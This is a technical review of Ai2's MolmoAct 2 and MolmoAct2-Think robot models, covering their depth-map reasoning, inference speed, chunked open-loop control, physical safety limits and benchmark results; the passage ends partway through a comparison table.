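MolmoAct2-Think has the same backbone and action expert as the standard MolmoAct 2, but its backbone first predicts a coarse depth map of the scene, which becomes part of the action expert's context. This is meant to give the model distances to use when it chooses a movement. To avoid the long delays of the first MolmoAct, Think predicts new depth only where the image has changed.

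### From a photograph to 100 codes

As it did for the first MolmoAct, Ai2 made the depth maps for training by running Depth Anything V2 on ordinary colour images. An encoder from that model compresses each 320 × 320 map into a 10 × 10 grid. The encoder is part of a VQ-VAE, a network that learns to compress an image into entries from a fixed list and to rebuild the image from them. For each grid cell, the encoder produces a vector, finds the closest of 128 learned vectors, and records that vector's number as the cell's code.

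Each code stands for a learned pattern of depth, such as a flat surface or an edge with a gap behind it. The codes aren't distances, so code 41 needn't resemble code 40. Each one carries seven bits, so the whole map takes only 700 bits.

Because this method needs no depth sensor, Ai2 could add depth maps to all the robot data it used for Think, including hobbyists' webcam recordings. But the training maps contain whatever errors Depth Anything V2 makes. The RealSense cameras on Ai2's two-arm rig can measure depth directly, but Think doesn't use those measurements.

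In datasets with several camera views, Fang and colleagues used depth from only the first view that had depth annotations. In LIBERO, that is the front camera, so the close-up wrist view has no depth codes.

The backbone has a token for each of the 128 codes and predicts them the way it predicts words, one cell at a time, row by row. A full map therefore takes 100 predictions before the action expert can start.

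### Reusing codes between calls

At each new call, the software shrinks the main camera image to 320 × 320 pixels and divides it into the same 10 × 10 grid. It then compares each patch with the same patch from the previous call. A patch has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. If $x_{t,i}$ is the list of numbers for patch $i$ at call $t$, the cosine similarity is

$$s_{t,i} = \frac{x_{t,i} \cdot x_{t-1,i}}{\|x_{t,i}\|\,\|x_{t-1,i}\|}.$$

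Where the similarity is at least 0.996, the software keeps the old code $b_{t-1,i}$. Where it is lower, the model predicts a new code $d_{t,i}$:

$$b_{t,i} = \begin{cases} d_{t,i} & \text{if } s_{t,i} < 0.996 \\ b_{t-1,i} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Even a small change in a patch can cross this threshold. Suppose a patch shows plain tabletop with every colour value at 150, and a dark gripper with values of 30 enters one corner. Once the gripper covers 13 of the 1,024 pixels, the similarity drops just below 0.996 and the cell needs a new code.

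Suppose an arm moves within a block of cells three wide and five tall, away from the edges of the image, so 15 of the 100 cells change. The model generates the 15 new codes one by one, but it can read each run of unchanged codes in a single pass. In row-by-row order, the unchanged codes form six runs, so the model needs about 21 passes instead of 100. Each new code can still depend on the unchanged codes that come before it.

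The measured gain is much smaller than this example suggests. In its announcement, Ai2 reports a 17% speed-up over predicting every cell, and times of about 790 milliseconds per call for Think and 180 for the standard model. If the 17% comes from the same test, predicting the full map would take 920 to 950 milliseconds per call. Reuse would then remove only about a fifth of the time that a full depth map adds, compared with nearly four-fifths in the 15-cell example, assuming every pass takes equally long.

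This is probably partly because the robot carries out a whole chunk of movement between calls, which can change much of the image. Switching between old and new codes also adds some overhead. Ai2 doesn't publish how many cells typically change.

A moving camera removes most of the saving because almost everything in the image shifts. For example, if a patch has a light surface with values of 150 on one side and a dark one with values of 30 on the other, divided by a vertical line down the middle, a sideways shift of one pixel lowers the similarity to 0.98. Most cells with any visible detail would need new codes, which would take nearly as much computation as a full map. Fang and colleagues therefore say the method helps most with third-person cameras.

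The order of the cameras therefore matters. *YAMBox2 groceries* describes a Think model for packing groceries with two YAM arms. It comes from hqfang, an account that appears to belong to Haoquan Fang, one of MolmoAct 2's two lead authors. According to its instructions, change detection uses only the first image, which on that rig comes from the fixed overhead camera. The moving cameras don't trigger new predictions, but a user who listed one of them first would lose most of the benefit.

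Colour also doesn't always change when depth does, or only when depth does. A shadow can trigger a needless prediction. Missing a change in depth is a more serious error. If the arm lifts a white box toward an overhead camera, a patch in the middle of the lid may stay equally white while its depth changes, so the map keeps an outdated code. The software can also miss gradual changes, because it compares each image only with the previous one, and the code may come from a much earlier image.

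Ai2 trained Think on maps with reused codes, so its training data included some outdated cells. But the training maps compare consecutive video frames, often a thirtieth of a second apart, while a running robot compares images one chunk apart. Smaller changes between frames are more likely to pass the threshold for reusing a code, so the training maps probably contain more outdated codes than the maps a robot uses. Fang and colleagues don't report how often a reused code is wrong.

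### Training the model to cope with bad depth

Think gets the same post-training as the standard model, except that its robot examples are split equally among three tasks: predicting an action, predicting a depth map, and predicting a depth map followed by an action. Fine-tuning for LIBERO drops the depth-only task and splits the examples equally between the other two, so the LIBERO version learns to act with or without first predicting a depth map.

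During training, the model predicts each code after reading the correct codes for the earlier cells. On a running robot, it reads its own predictions instead, which may be wrong. To prepare it for this, Ai2 replaced 10% of the depth codes in the input with random ones during fine-tuning but left the target codes unchanged. With about ten wrong codes in each map, neither the backbone nor the action expert can safely rely on any single code.

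The LIBERO version also has a learned gate that controls how strongly the depth tokens affect the action expert. For each of the 36 layers, the software averages the value vectors of all the other tokens, such as those for the images and the instruction. If $c_\ell$ is this average for layer $\ell$, the gate is

$$g_\ell = \sigma(w_\ell^\top c_\ell + b_\ell), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

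Training adjusts $w_\ell$ and $b_\ell$. The software multiplies the keys and values of the depth tokens by $g_\ell$, which lies between 0 and 1, and leaves those of the other tokens unchanged.

Ai2 initialized $b_\ell$ to −4. When the other term is close to zero, the gate is $\sigma(-4) \approx 0.018$, so a depth token contributes less than 2% of what it would with the same attention and no gate. Fine-tuning therefore begins with an expert that works almost as if there were no depth map, and can open the gate at any layer where depth helps predict the movement.

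The gate can vary with the scene and the instruction, but its calculation doesn't use the depth codes, so it can't respond to a mistake in the depth map. It also applies the same factor to all 100 cells, so it can't reduce the weight of one bad cell and keep the rest.

Ai2's announcement says the system uses depth prediction only when it is expected to improve performance, but the technical report describes no mechanism that does this. The patch comparison measures change in the image, whether or not the change matters to the task, and the gate acts only after the model has already spent time on the depth map.

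According to the model cards, the user decides whether to use depth reasoning. In Ai2's instructions for the LIBERO version, one setting turns depth on and another turns on the reuse of old codes. The user's program also has to pass the saved map from each call to the next, or the model will predict all 100 cells again. The grocery-packing version has depth on by default, while the example for Ai2's RoboDojo version turns it off. The cards don't mention any step in which the model estimates whether depth would help.

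### Does depth improve performance?

The only direct comparison between Think and the standard model is on LIBERO, with 500 trials in each of the four suites:

| Suite | MolmoAct 2 | MolmoAct2-Think | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 98.8% | 5 |
| Object | 100.0% | 99.8% | −1 |
| Goal | 97.8% | 98.4% | 3 |
| Long | 93.2% | 95.4% | 11 |
| All | 97.2% | 98.1% | 18 |

(Fang and colleagues give Think's Goal score as 98.5% in their main results and 98.4% in their ablations. Only the lower figure is possible with 500 trials.)

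Think failed 38 times in 2,000 trials, about a third fewer than the standard model's 56. The difference of 0.9 percentage points is about 1.9 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 1.8 points. Fang and colleagues call the gain real and point out that it is largest on the Long suite, which leaves the most room for improvement. That pattern is encouraging, but the difference on Long alone is only 1.5 standard errors.

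Ai2 also trained each model only once and chose the best-performing checkpoint, at 40,000 steps for the standard model and 30,000 for Think. If it chose the checkpoints by their LIBERO scores, both results are probably a little too high, and the difference between them is less certain than you would expect from the number of trials.

Small changes to the standard model's training can produce similar gains without depth. In one of Ai2's ablations, a standard model that skipped action-token training during fine-tuning scored 95.0% on Long, nearly as high as Think, although its overall average was lower. Hugging Face trained the standard LIBERO model for 10,000 more steps and got 98.25% overall and 96.6% on Long, both slightly better than Think.

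The Hugging Face result isn't a controlled comparison. Its tests let the simulated objects settle for 50 steps before each trial, and according to its guide, waiting only ten steps can lower the score. Think might also have improved with more training. Still, LIBERO scores are already so close to the maximum that the benchmark can't show whether depth reasoning is worth the extra time.

Fang and colleagues also removed parts of Think's fine-tuning recipe:

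| Fine-tuning recipe | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth before every action; no noise or gate | 97.6% | 99.6% | 96.6% | 96.2% | 97.50% |
| Half the examples without depth; no noise or gate | 98.8% | 99.8% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 97.65% |
| Half the examples without depth; noise and gate | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.4% | 95.4% | 98.10% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that depth works best when the model learns to handle imperfect maps and keeps a strong ability to act without them. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Adding the noise and the gate produced nine more successes in 2,000 trials, about one standard error, and all nine were on Goal. Because Ai2 added the two together, we also can't tell which one helped. The simplest recipe did best on Long, the suite that Fang and colleagues single out as showing the clearest benefit from depth.

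A more informative test would run the trained Think model with depth switched off. If it still scored about 98%, the benefit would come from learning to predict depth during training, and users could skip the slow depth step on the robot. If the score fell, the depth map itself would be contributing. The software has a setting for this, and hqfang's instructions suggest using it for an ablation, but neither Ai2 nor hqfang reports results from one.

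Fang and colleagues say they will compare Think with the standard model on benchmarks including MolmoSpaces and MolmoBot, two simulated tests of household tasks, but they report no Think results for either. The standard model fails most of the tasks in both, so an improvement would be much easier to detect there than on LIBERO.

Evidence from real robots is equally limited. The model in one robustness test on the two-arm rig is listed as MolmoAct2-Think, but the test doesn't include the standard version for comparison. The grocery-packing model is reported with an average error on a single recording, which measures how closely it reproduces an operator's commands, not whether it can pack groceries.

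Outsiders would need to do some of their own training to fill this gap. Ai2 describes the general Think model as a starting point for fine-tuning. It directs people who want a ready-to-run version to the LIBERO model, which works in simulation. Hugging Face's LeRobot software supports only the standard model.

### Does the depth map explain the movement?

Ai2 presents the depth map as a way to understand the model as well as improve it. The LIBERO version returns the depth codes along with the movement, and its model card recommends using the map, where possible, to monitor actions before a robot carries them out. The codes are numbers from 0 to 127, so a person would first have to turn them into a picture with the matching VQ-VAE decoder.

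The depth map could reveal some mistakes. If a box stands in front of the arm but the map shows empty space, an operator has good reason to stop the robot. The operator would also need to check whether the cell's code is current, since an outdated one could produce the same error.

A correct map is much less informative. It doesn't identify the object the robot is about to pick up, so the robot could produce a perfect depth map and still reach for the wrong mug. The grid is also coarse. If the camera sees a table one metre wide, each cell covers about ten centimetres, which is too large to show whether the gripper is lined up with a pipette.

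More fundamentally, the movement may not depend much on the map. The action expert still has direct access to the backbone's information about the images, and the activation-patching study of MolmoAct 2 found that this information includes the target's location. The gate can reduce the influence of the depth codes at every layer. Fang and colleagues report only its starting value, so it's unclear how far it opened during training. Training with random codes also works against a close link between map and movement, because the model learns to act sensibly when parts of the map are wrong.

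Researchers could test whether the depth map affects the robot's movement by keeping the images fixed and replacing the depth codes with those from another scene. If the arm then reached too far or steered around an obstacle that wasn't there, that would show the map affects movement. If nothing changed, the map would be closer to a by-product. The weights are public, so outsiders could run this test and measure the gate on real inputs. Until someone does, the depth map is better evidence of what the model can infer about the scene than of why the robot moved.

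The first MolmoAct's planned path showed the intended movement more directly. Ai2's announcement mentions visual traces, but the published instructions for Think have no input for a path. The example calls take camera images, a written task, the robot's state and various settings. A user could draw a line on the camera image, but Fang and colleagues don't describe training the model to follow one.

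## How fast does it act, and can it react to surprises?

The time a model takes to compute a movement limits how soon a robot can respond. In its announcement, Ai2 says that MolmoAct 2 runs up to 37 times faster than the first MolmoAct. It timed single calls in the LIBERO environment on one H100:

| Model | Time per call | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| First MolmoAct | 6,700 ms | |
| MolmoAct2-Think | 790 ms | 8.5 times |
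| MolmoAct 2 | 180 ms | 37 times |

The 37-fold gain belongs to the standard model. Think is the closer match to the first MolmoAct, because both predict depth before a movement.

The speedup may be larger than claimed when measured per command. On LIBERO, each call to MolmoAct 2 plans ten commands, while the first MolmoAct's arm carried out eight per call. If the 6,700 ms covers those eight, the computing time per command fell from about 840 ms to 18 ms, a 47-fold gain.

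### Where the speed comes from

Fang and colleagues report speed as the number of commands planned per second of computing, in hertz (Hz). Dividing the ten commands in a LIBERO chunk by each rate gives the time per call:

| Method | MolmoAct 2 | MolmoAct2-Think |
|---|---|---|
| Action expert, original software | 23.02 Hz (434 ms) | 8.04 Hz (1,244 ms) |
| Action expert with caching | 27.39 Hz (365 ms) | 9.72 Hz (1,029 ms) |
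| Action expert with caching and CUDA Graphs | 55.79 Hz (179 ms) | 12.71 Hz (787 ms) |
| Action tokens, with the same optimisations | 14.17 Hz (706 ms) | 6.82 Hz (1,466 ms) |

The last two rows show that, with the same optimisations, the action expert's continuous output is almost four times as fast as generating action tokens with the language model. The language model has to run again for every token, while the much smaller expert needs only ten steps, however many commands the chunk contains.

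The images, instruction and robot state stay the same during those ten steps, and only the noisy movement and the flow-matching time change. The software can therefore prepare the backbone's keys and values for the expert once, cache them and reuse them at every step.

CUDA Graphs, a feature of Nvidia's software, reduce another delay, the time the graphics processor spends waiting for instructions. Normally the main processor sends it one small operation at a time. The expert runs 36 blocks in each of its ten steps, and each block involves several operations, so waiting takes up much of the graphics processor's time. A CUDA Graph records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single instruction.

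This works well for the standard model because the sequence is always the same. In Think, the number of new depth codes varies from call to call, so Ai2 could record only parts of the depth prediction. Even so, the two optimisations together save more time in Think (457 ms) than in the standard model (255 ms). Think's percentage gain is smaller because it has much more computing left to do.

The 37-fold figure combines a roughly 15-fold gain from the new model with a 2.4-fold gain from these optimisations. Similar tuning might have made the first MolmoAct faster too, so the 2.4-fold gain is weaker evidence of a faster design. The AI Economy reported 450 ms for the base model and 1,300 ms for the depth-reasoning version, close to the unoptimised times. CUDA Graphs are optional in Hugging Face's LeRobot software, and users who leave them off can expect roughly half the headline speed.

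### Speeds on smaller computers

Fang and colleagues timed the model only on an H100, which few laboratories would put next to a robot arm. An outside group has tested the two-arm YAM version on a Jetson AGX Thor, a compact Nvidia computer for robots. According to agents2agents' *MolmoAct2 BimanualYAM engines for Jetson AGX Thor*, generating a chunk of 30 commands takes 611.3 ms with the PyTorch software and 113.4 ms with TensorRT, which compiles a network for a particular Nvidia chip.

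The tuned Thor is faster than Ai2's H100, even though it generates three times as many commands. Better software evidently matters as much as a more powerful processor. The timing alone doesn't show whether the compiled model completes tasks as reliably as the original.

Other robot models can run faster still. Allshire and colleagues tested two on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. One takes 17.5 ms per chunk. Its backbone is slightly smaller than MolmoAct 2's, at 4.3 billion parameters, and its action network has only 45 million parameters, compared with 621 million in MolmoAct 2's action expert.

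The expert's size can't explain most of the difference, though, because Allshire and colleagues' other model runs a 1.9-billion-parameter action network ten times per chunk and still takes only 36.3 ms. Both of their models use smaller images than MolmoAct 2, and they compiled each model in full, whereas Ai2's CUDA Graph for the standard model covers only the expert's ten steps. Numerical precision may matter too. Allshire and colleagues use 16-bit numbers, but Hugging Face's command for replicating Ai2's LIBERO scores uses 32-bit ones. If Ai2 also timed the model at 32 bits, switching to 16 could make it considerably faster.

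*Real-Time Inference on Thor & RTX*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, reports 17.58 ms on an RTX 5090 for π0.5, MolmoAct 2's main rival, though this is a developer's figure for its own software. On the Thor, Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor* reports about 126 ms for Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 in ordinary PyTorch, about a fifth of MolmoAct 2's PyTorch time. But that test used one camera and four denoising steps, while MolmoAct 2 normally uses three cameras on the YAM rig and ten steps. These comparisons are too loose to rank the models, but they suggest that current hardware allows times well below MolmoAct 2's 180 ms.

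### Why 55.79 Hz isn't a reaction rate

A robot that reacted 55.79 times a second would notice a change within about 18 ms. MolmoAct 2 doesn't do this. The figure comes from

$$\text{control rate} = \frac{\text{commands per chunk}}{\text{time per call}} = \frac{10}{0.179\ \text{s}} \approx 55.8\ \text{Hz}.$$

Putting more commands into each chunk raises this rate without making the robot react sooner. By the same formula, the tuned Thor reaches 265 Hz because its chunks have 30 commands. Fang and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the 55.79 Hz figure measures chunk throughput, not reaction speed.

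The model takes 179 ms per call, so it could process new images at most 5.6 times a second. In practice it does so less than once a second, because the robot carries out the whole one-second chunk first. Engineers call this open-loop execution, since new camera images can't change the movement during a chunk.

The rate still shows whether a model computes commands fast enough to keep up with the robot's motion. LIBERO needs ten commands a second. The first MolmoAct planned only about 1.2 a second, while MolmoAct 2 plans well over ten and Think slightly more than ten.

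### A cup that moves during a chunk

Suppose a YAM arm is reaching for a cup, and each call takes 0.18 seconds, as in Ai2's LIBERO test. (Three cameras and longer chunks could make it a little slower.)

1. At 0 seconds, the arm starts a chunk of 30 commands.
2. At 0.2 seconds, after six commands, someone bumps the cup a few centimetres to the left.
3. The arm carries out the other 24 commands as planned. It reaches for the cup's old position and may close its gripper on air or knock the cup over.
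4. At 1 second, the chunk ends and the model receives images that show the cup in its new place.
5. At 1.18 seconds, the arm starts a corrected movement.

The response comes 0.98 seconds after the bump, and only 0.18 seconds of that is computing. In general, if a chunk lasts $C$ seconds, a call takes $L$ seconds and the bump comes $b$ seconds into the chunk, the delay is

$$(C - b) + L.$$

The delay is longest when a bump comes just after the cameras have taken their images and before the arm has started to move. It is then $C + 2L$, or 1.36 seconds.

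The same sum for all three models shows how much the speed-up helps with surprises:

| Model | Movement per call | Share of time spent waiting | Delay after a bump at 0.2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First MolmoAct | 0.8 seconds | 89% | 7.3 seconds |
| MolmoAct2-Think | 1 second | 44% | 1.59 seconds |
| MolmoAct 2 | 1 second | 15% | 0.98 seconds |

MolmoAct 2 responds about seven times faster than its predecessor, a large improvement but far less than 37-fold. Further reductions in computing time would add little on their own, since halving it would only cut the delay from 0.98 to 0.89 seconds.

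Shortening the movement helps more. LeRobot has a setting for how many commands the robot carries out before it calls the model again. If the robot carries out only 10 of the 30 commands, the delay after the same bump falls to 0.31 seconds. But this triples the number of transitions between chunks, and if the arm waits during each call, it stands still about 35% of the time.

### Jerks between chunks

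The other weakness of open-loop chunks is the transitions between them, which Ai2 says in the announcement can look jerky. MolmoAct 2 generates each chunk separately, starting from new random noise, and nothing in its training ties the start of one chunk to the end of the last.

For example, suppose a joint has been turning one degree per command and ends a chunk at 40 degrees. If the next chunk starts with a target of 38.5 degrees, the joint has to go from turning forward at 30 degrees a second to turning back at 45. The new images may have slightly changed the model's plan, or the new noise may have sent the arm around the other side of an obstacle.

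The robot state also does little to help the model match the arm's speed, because it includes the joints' positions but not their speeds. In the training recordings, the arm is usually already moving when a chunk begins. On a robot that waits for each call, the arm starts from rest, so even a sensible chunk may begin with a jolt.

### Planning the next chunk while moving

Real-time chunking tackles both the jerks and the slow reactions by generating the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the current one. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) introduced the method. It works without retraining on any VLA that uses diffusion or flow matching.

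The arm keeps carrying out commands from the old chunk while the new one is being computed, so the new chunk can't change those commands. The method fixes them as the beginning, or prefix, of the new chunk and uses flow matching to generate a continuation that fits them. This lets the arm switch chunks without stopping or suddenly changing direction.

With MolmoAct 2 on an H100, the arm carries out 5.4 commands in 0.18 seconds, so the prefix would be six commands. If each call started as soon as the last one finished, the model would receive new images about every 0.2 seconds. The arm would then respond to the bumped cup 0.2 to 0.4 seconds after the cup moved, instead of 0.98 seconds.

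This avoids pauses only if a call takes at most half as long as a chunk lasts. Each chunk arrives one call after the cameras took its images, so its remaining commands have to last through another call. The standard model meets this condition easily. Think takes 0.79 seconds to produce a one-second chunk, so the arm would run out of commands and have to wait. The YAM version on a Thor would also have to wait with PyTorch, but not with TensorRT.

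Allshire and colleagues' experiments give the best idea of how the method might work here, because they also use two YAM arms, 30 commands a second and 30-command chunks. They use a later variant of the method, which trains the model to continue from prefixes of varying length, from zero to seven commands, so that one model can work with different delays.

The group found that a prefix can make the robot less responsive. In one trial, an arm missed the bottle it was meant to pick up. With a prefix, the arm continued toward the bin in the next chunk as if it were holding the bottle. It moved less smoothly without one, but adjusted for the missed grasp. The model had apparently learned to continue the existing motion, giving less weight to what the cameras showed.

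Allshire and colleagues then compared two prefix lengths on folding T-shirts, with ten trials each:

| Prefix | Shirts folded | Average score out of 5 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 commands | 5 of 10 | 3.9 | 309 seconds |
| 1 command | 8 of 10 | 4.6 | 237 seconds |

Ten trials are too few to show how large the effect is, but its direction is consistent with the missed bottle. The effect, if real, would also give Ai2 a good reason to make MolmoAct 2 faster. Allshire and colleagues' models compute a chunk in about the time the arm takes to execute one command, so they can use a very short prefix. MolmoAct 2 would need a prefix of six commands on an H100 or four on the tuned Thor.

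Ai2's released models don't use real-time chunking, and Fang and colleagues list its absence as a limitation. The LeRobot version may not support it either. Hugging Face's *Real-Time Chunking (RTC)* guide names π0, π0.5 and the smaller SmolVLA as examples of suitable models, but its guide to MolmoAct 2 doesn't mention the method. The action expert uses flow matching, so there is no obvious obstacle in principle to adding the method. A developer would have to add the prefix to the expert's ten steps and probably record a new CUDA Graph. They would then need to test whether the arm still responds when it has missed something.

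### Protections outside the model

In the *MolmoAct2* model card, Ai2 recommends that users of physical robots limit the arm's speed, workspace, torque and contact force, follow the manufacturer's safety guidelines, and have an emergency stop and human supervision. It also suggests checking movements before the robot carries them out, for example by running them in a simulator.

Almost all of these protections lie outside the model. The robot's controller or separate software has to enforce the limits, the emergency stop has to work whatever the model predicts, and the supervisor has to pay attention. The exception is the depth map, which the card suggests using to monitor movements where possible. Only Think produces a depth map, so users of the standard model don't have this check.

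Limits set outside the model, such as a speed limit, matter more when the robot runs each chunk of actions open-loop, without reacting to new observations. A gripper moving at 25 centimetres a second travels 25 centimetres during a one-second chunk, even if something appears in front of it. Halving the speed limit halves that distance, but a faster model call doesn't change it.

Contact is a particular concern because MolmoAct 2 receives no force or touch measurements. If the arm hits the edge of a table early in a chunk, the remaining commands may keep setting targets beyond it, and a typical motor controller pushes harder the further the arm is from its target. A force limit in the controller can stop this well before the model gets another image.

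One safety advantage of chunks is that software can check a full second of planned motion before the arm starts and reject any chunk that would take the arm outside the workspace or over the speed limit. The check can't account for a person who reaches onto the table afterward, so the robot still needs a force limit and someone ready to stop it.

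## How well does it work out of the box?

According to Ai2, MolmoAct 2 works "out of the box", meaning it can handle new objects in a new room without demonstrations from the user. However, the robot has to be one of the three supported set-ups, with the matching version of the model. This restriction, which Fang and colleagues list among the model's limitations, excludes humanoids, mobile robots, robots with fingered hands and other two-armed robots.

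Fang and colleagues tested the DROID version out of the box on two simulated benchmarks and a real Franka arm, and the SO-100/101 version on a real SO-100. They report no such test of the two-arm YAM version. All their two-arm results come from models they trained further for the tasks being tested, although Ai2's announcement promotes two-arm skills as ready to use.

### Simulated household tasks

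MolmoSpaces is Ai2's simulator of household scenes. Its benchmark uses a virtual Franka arm with the cameras and gripper arranged as in DROID, so any model trained on DROID can attempt the tasks. The benchmark has four kinds of task, and each episode involves only one short task, such as closing a drawer.

| Task | MolmoAct 2 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 43.7% | 36.4% |
| Pick up and place | 26.7% | 13.6% |
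| Open | 9.5% | 22.7% |
| Close | 70.8% | 65.1% |
| Average | 37.7% | 34.5% |

The 3.2-point lead is probably real, though the reported margins of error seem to be mislabeled. Fang and colleagues give margins of 2.0 to 3.1 points for the individual scores and call them standard errors. If that's right, the lead is only about 1.7 standard errors and could be due to chance, which contradicts their statement that the trial counts are large enough for significance. But the margins are more likely to be 95% ranges, which are about twice as wide as standard errors, since a later paper gives the same π0.5 scores with margins half the size. In that case the lead is more than three standard errors.

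MolmoAct 2 also has a clear weakness in opening tasks, which the average doesn't show. It scored the lowest of the four models that attempted them, and less than half as high as π0.5. To open a drawer or door, the gripper has to hold the handle and follow its path, whereas a push can be enough to close one. DROID consists mostly of simple pick-and-place recordings, so it offers little practice at opening. π0.5 trained on a large private dataset before DROID. That dataset may have contained more doors and drawers, but outsiders can't check.

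The second benchmark, MolmoBot, has harder objects and scenes. (It shares its name with Ai2's simulation-trained robot model.) Four of its tests involve picking objects up and three involve placing them, with 1,000 episodes per test. MolmoAct 2 averaged 20.6%, and π0.5 averaged 10.0%.

These averages count a placement as successful if the object was in the right place at any moment, even if the robot then knocked it over or picked it up again. The scores are lower when only the final position counts:

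| Placing test | MolmoAct 2, any moment | MolmoAct 2, at the end | π0.5, any moment | π0.5, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pick-and-place | 15.8% | 7.8% | 11.7% | 7.6% |
| Next to another object | 20.9% | 14.4% | 8.2% | 6.2% |
| Target chosen by colour | 17.2% | 8.8% | 10.4% | 6.7% |

In half of the ordinary pick-and-place episodes where MolmoAct 2 succeeded at some point, the object was no longer in place at the end. Judged by final position, its lead over π0.5 on this test almost disappears. Final position is the better measure for someone who wants a mug to stay on a tray. Using it for all three placing tests lowers the overall averages to 17.3% for MolmoAct 2 and 8.6% for π0.5. MolmoAct 2 is still about twice as successful overall, mainly because it is much better at picking things up.

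Fang and colleagues note that robots sometimes keep picking up an object they have already placed correctly. One possible cause, which nobody has tested, is the training data. Ai2 removed the idle stretches from DROID so that the model wouldn't learn to freeze, but this may also have removed examples of an arm staying still after it finished.

MolmoAct 2 also did worse when the camera was placed randomly, succeeding in 15.4% of episodes on one picking test, compared with 20.5% without the random placement. Its training used shuffled camera order and slightly cropped and rotated images, but these evidently didn't eliminate its sensitivity to camera position.

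### Harder scenes

In November 2026, Fan, Wang and colleagues repeated the MolmoSpaces test in *OmniAct*. Their own model, also called OmniAct, learns from a million computer-generated robot bodies. Five of the researchers also worked on MolmoAct 2, including Xiang Fan, who led the development of MolmoAct2-Think, so the study isn't independent of the MolmoAct 2 team. But any bias would probably favour OmniAct.

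On the original scenes, they got almost the same overall result for MolmoAct 2 as Ai2 had, 37.9%. MolmoSpaces has since added harder objects and more variation in lighting, camera position, robot position and wording. On these newer scenes, π0.5 came out ahead:

| Task | Episodes | MolmoAct 2 | π0.5 | MolmoBot (the model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 647 | 27.4% | 29.5% | 90.4% |
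| Pick up and place | 474 | 18.6% | 17.2% | 78.9% |
| Place by colour | 394 | 10.4% | 14.1% | 78.7% |
| Place next to an object | 304 | 12.8% | 16.0% | 42.4% |
| Open | 551 | 19.0% | 43.1% | 18.3% |
| Close | 252 | 76.3% | 73.4% | 61.1% |
| All | 2,622 | 22.5% | 28.2% | 63.0% |

(Weighting the task scores by the number of episodes gives totals of 24.5% for MolmoAct 2 and 30.5% for π0.5, about two points higher than the paper's. The gap between them is about the same.)

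Most of the gap comes from the opening tasks. Without them, MolmoAct 2 would score 26% and π0.5 27%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The more important change is in picking up objects, where MolmoAct 2 led 48.3% to 36.4% on the original scenes but lost more than two-fifths of its successes on the harder ones, while π0.5 lost about a fifth. Both models got worse as Fan and colleagues added the changes to the picking test one after another.

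MolmoBot did far better than either, but it was trained on demonstrations from MolmoSpaces. MolmoAct 2's robot training used only recordings from real cameras. Its low scores therefore partly reflect the visual difference between simulated and real images, and don't predict how often it would succeed in a real kitchen.

As of 5 December 2026, MolmoAct 2 wasn't on Nvidia's RoboLab leaderboard, which would allow a comparison outside Ai2's own simulator, and Nvidia has paused submissions. The leaderboard does include π0.5, which succeeded in 28.0% of 1,200 episodes. The top entry, AMP1, uses a language model as an agent and reached 86.0%. Beating π0.5 is therefore no longer enough to put a model near the front of the field, at least in simulation.

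### Ai2's tests on a real Franka arm

For the real-world test, Fang and colleagues set up a Franka arm in a kitchen and gave five tasks each to MolmoBot and the DROID versions of MolmoAct 2 and π0.5. They put the objects in three different positions for each task and ran five trials per position. They say the objects and the room were new to the models.

| Task | MolmoAct 2 | π0.5 | MolmoBot |
|---|---|---|---|
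| Apple on a plate | 15 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Pipette in a tray | 13 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Red cube inside a roll of tape | 14 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Knife in a box | 14 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Total | 56 of 60 | 27 of 60 | 32 of 60 |
| Several objects in a bowl (partial credit) | 62.0% | 46.2% | 28.6% |

This is MolmoAct 2's strongest out-of-the-box result. Ai2 reports averages of 87.1% for MolmoAct 2, 48.4% for MolmoBot and 45.2% for π0.5. These averages include the bowl task, in which a robot could earn a third or two-thirds of the credit without finishing, so they aren't pure success rates.

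π0.5 did so badly mainly because of the third position. On the four pass-or-fail tasks, it succeeded in 25 of 40 trials at the first two positions but only 2 of 20 at the third. MolmoBot did better at the third, succeeding in 16 of 20 trials there and 16 of 40 at the first two. MolmoAct 2 did about equally well at all three. Without the third position, it still leads π0.5 by 37 successes to 25, but this margin is much smaller than in the headline figures.

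The 60 trials also provide less information than 60 separate situations would, because they cover 12 arrangements of objects and repeated attempts at the same arrangement often had the same outcome. For example, π0.5 failed all five attempts at the third position on three of the four tasks. Different positions could have changed its total considerably.

The technical report's main text describes the camera positions as randomly initialised and different from those in the training data, while the appendix describes them as fixed for all three models. Both descriptions can be true if Ai2 chose an arbitrary position once and kept it. In that case, the test shows that MolmoAct 2 could work from one unfamiliar view, which may have suited it better than π0.5, but not that users can put the camera anywhere.

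### Franka tests by other groups

The OmniAct study also tested each model on a real Franka arm, using one pick-and-place task with 20 starting arrangements, some at the limit of the arm's reach. MolmoAct 2's DROID version succeeded in 14, π0.5 in 13 and MolmoBot in 8. DreamZero, a much larger model with 14 billion parameters, succeeded in 15. With so few trials, MolmoAct 2, π0.5 and DreamZero are effectively tied.

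MolmoAct 2 did worse in *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, a July 2026 comparison by Chen, Jain and colleagues at the University of Washington and Microsoft. The paper shares no authors with the MolmoAct 2 report. The researchers ran ten trials of each of eight tasks on a Franka arm in the DROID set-up, changing the position of the objects and the wording of the instruction every time.

| Task | MolmoAct 2 | π0.5 |
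|---|---|---|
| Banana on a plate | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Block in a basket | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Baseball in a bucket | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Apple, then bread, in a bowl | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Bread out of a cluttered box | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Close a drawer | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Fold a cloth into a triangle | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
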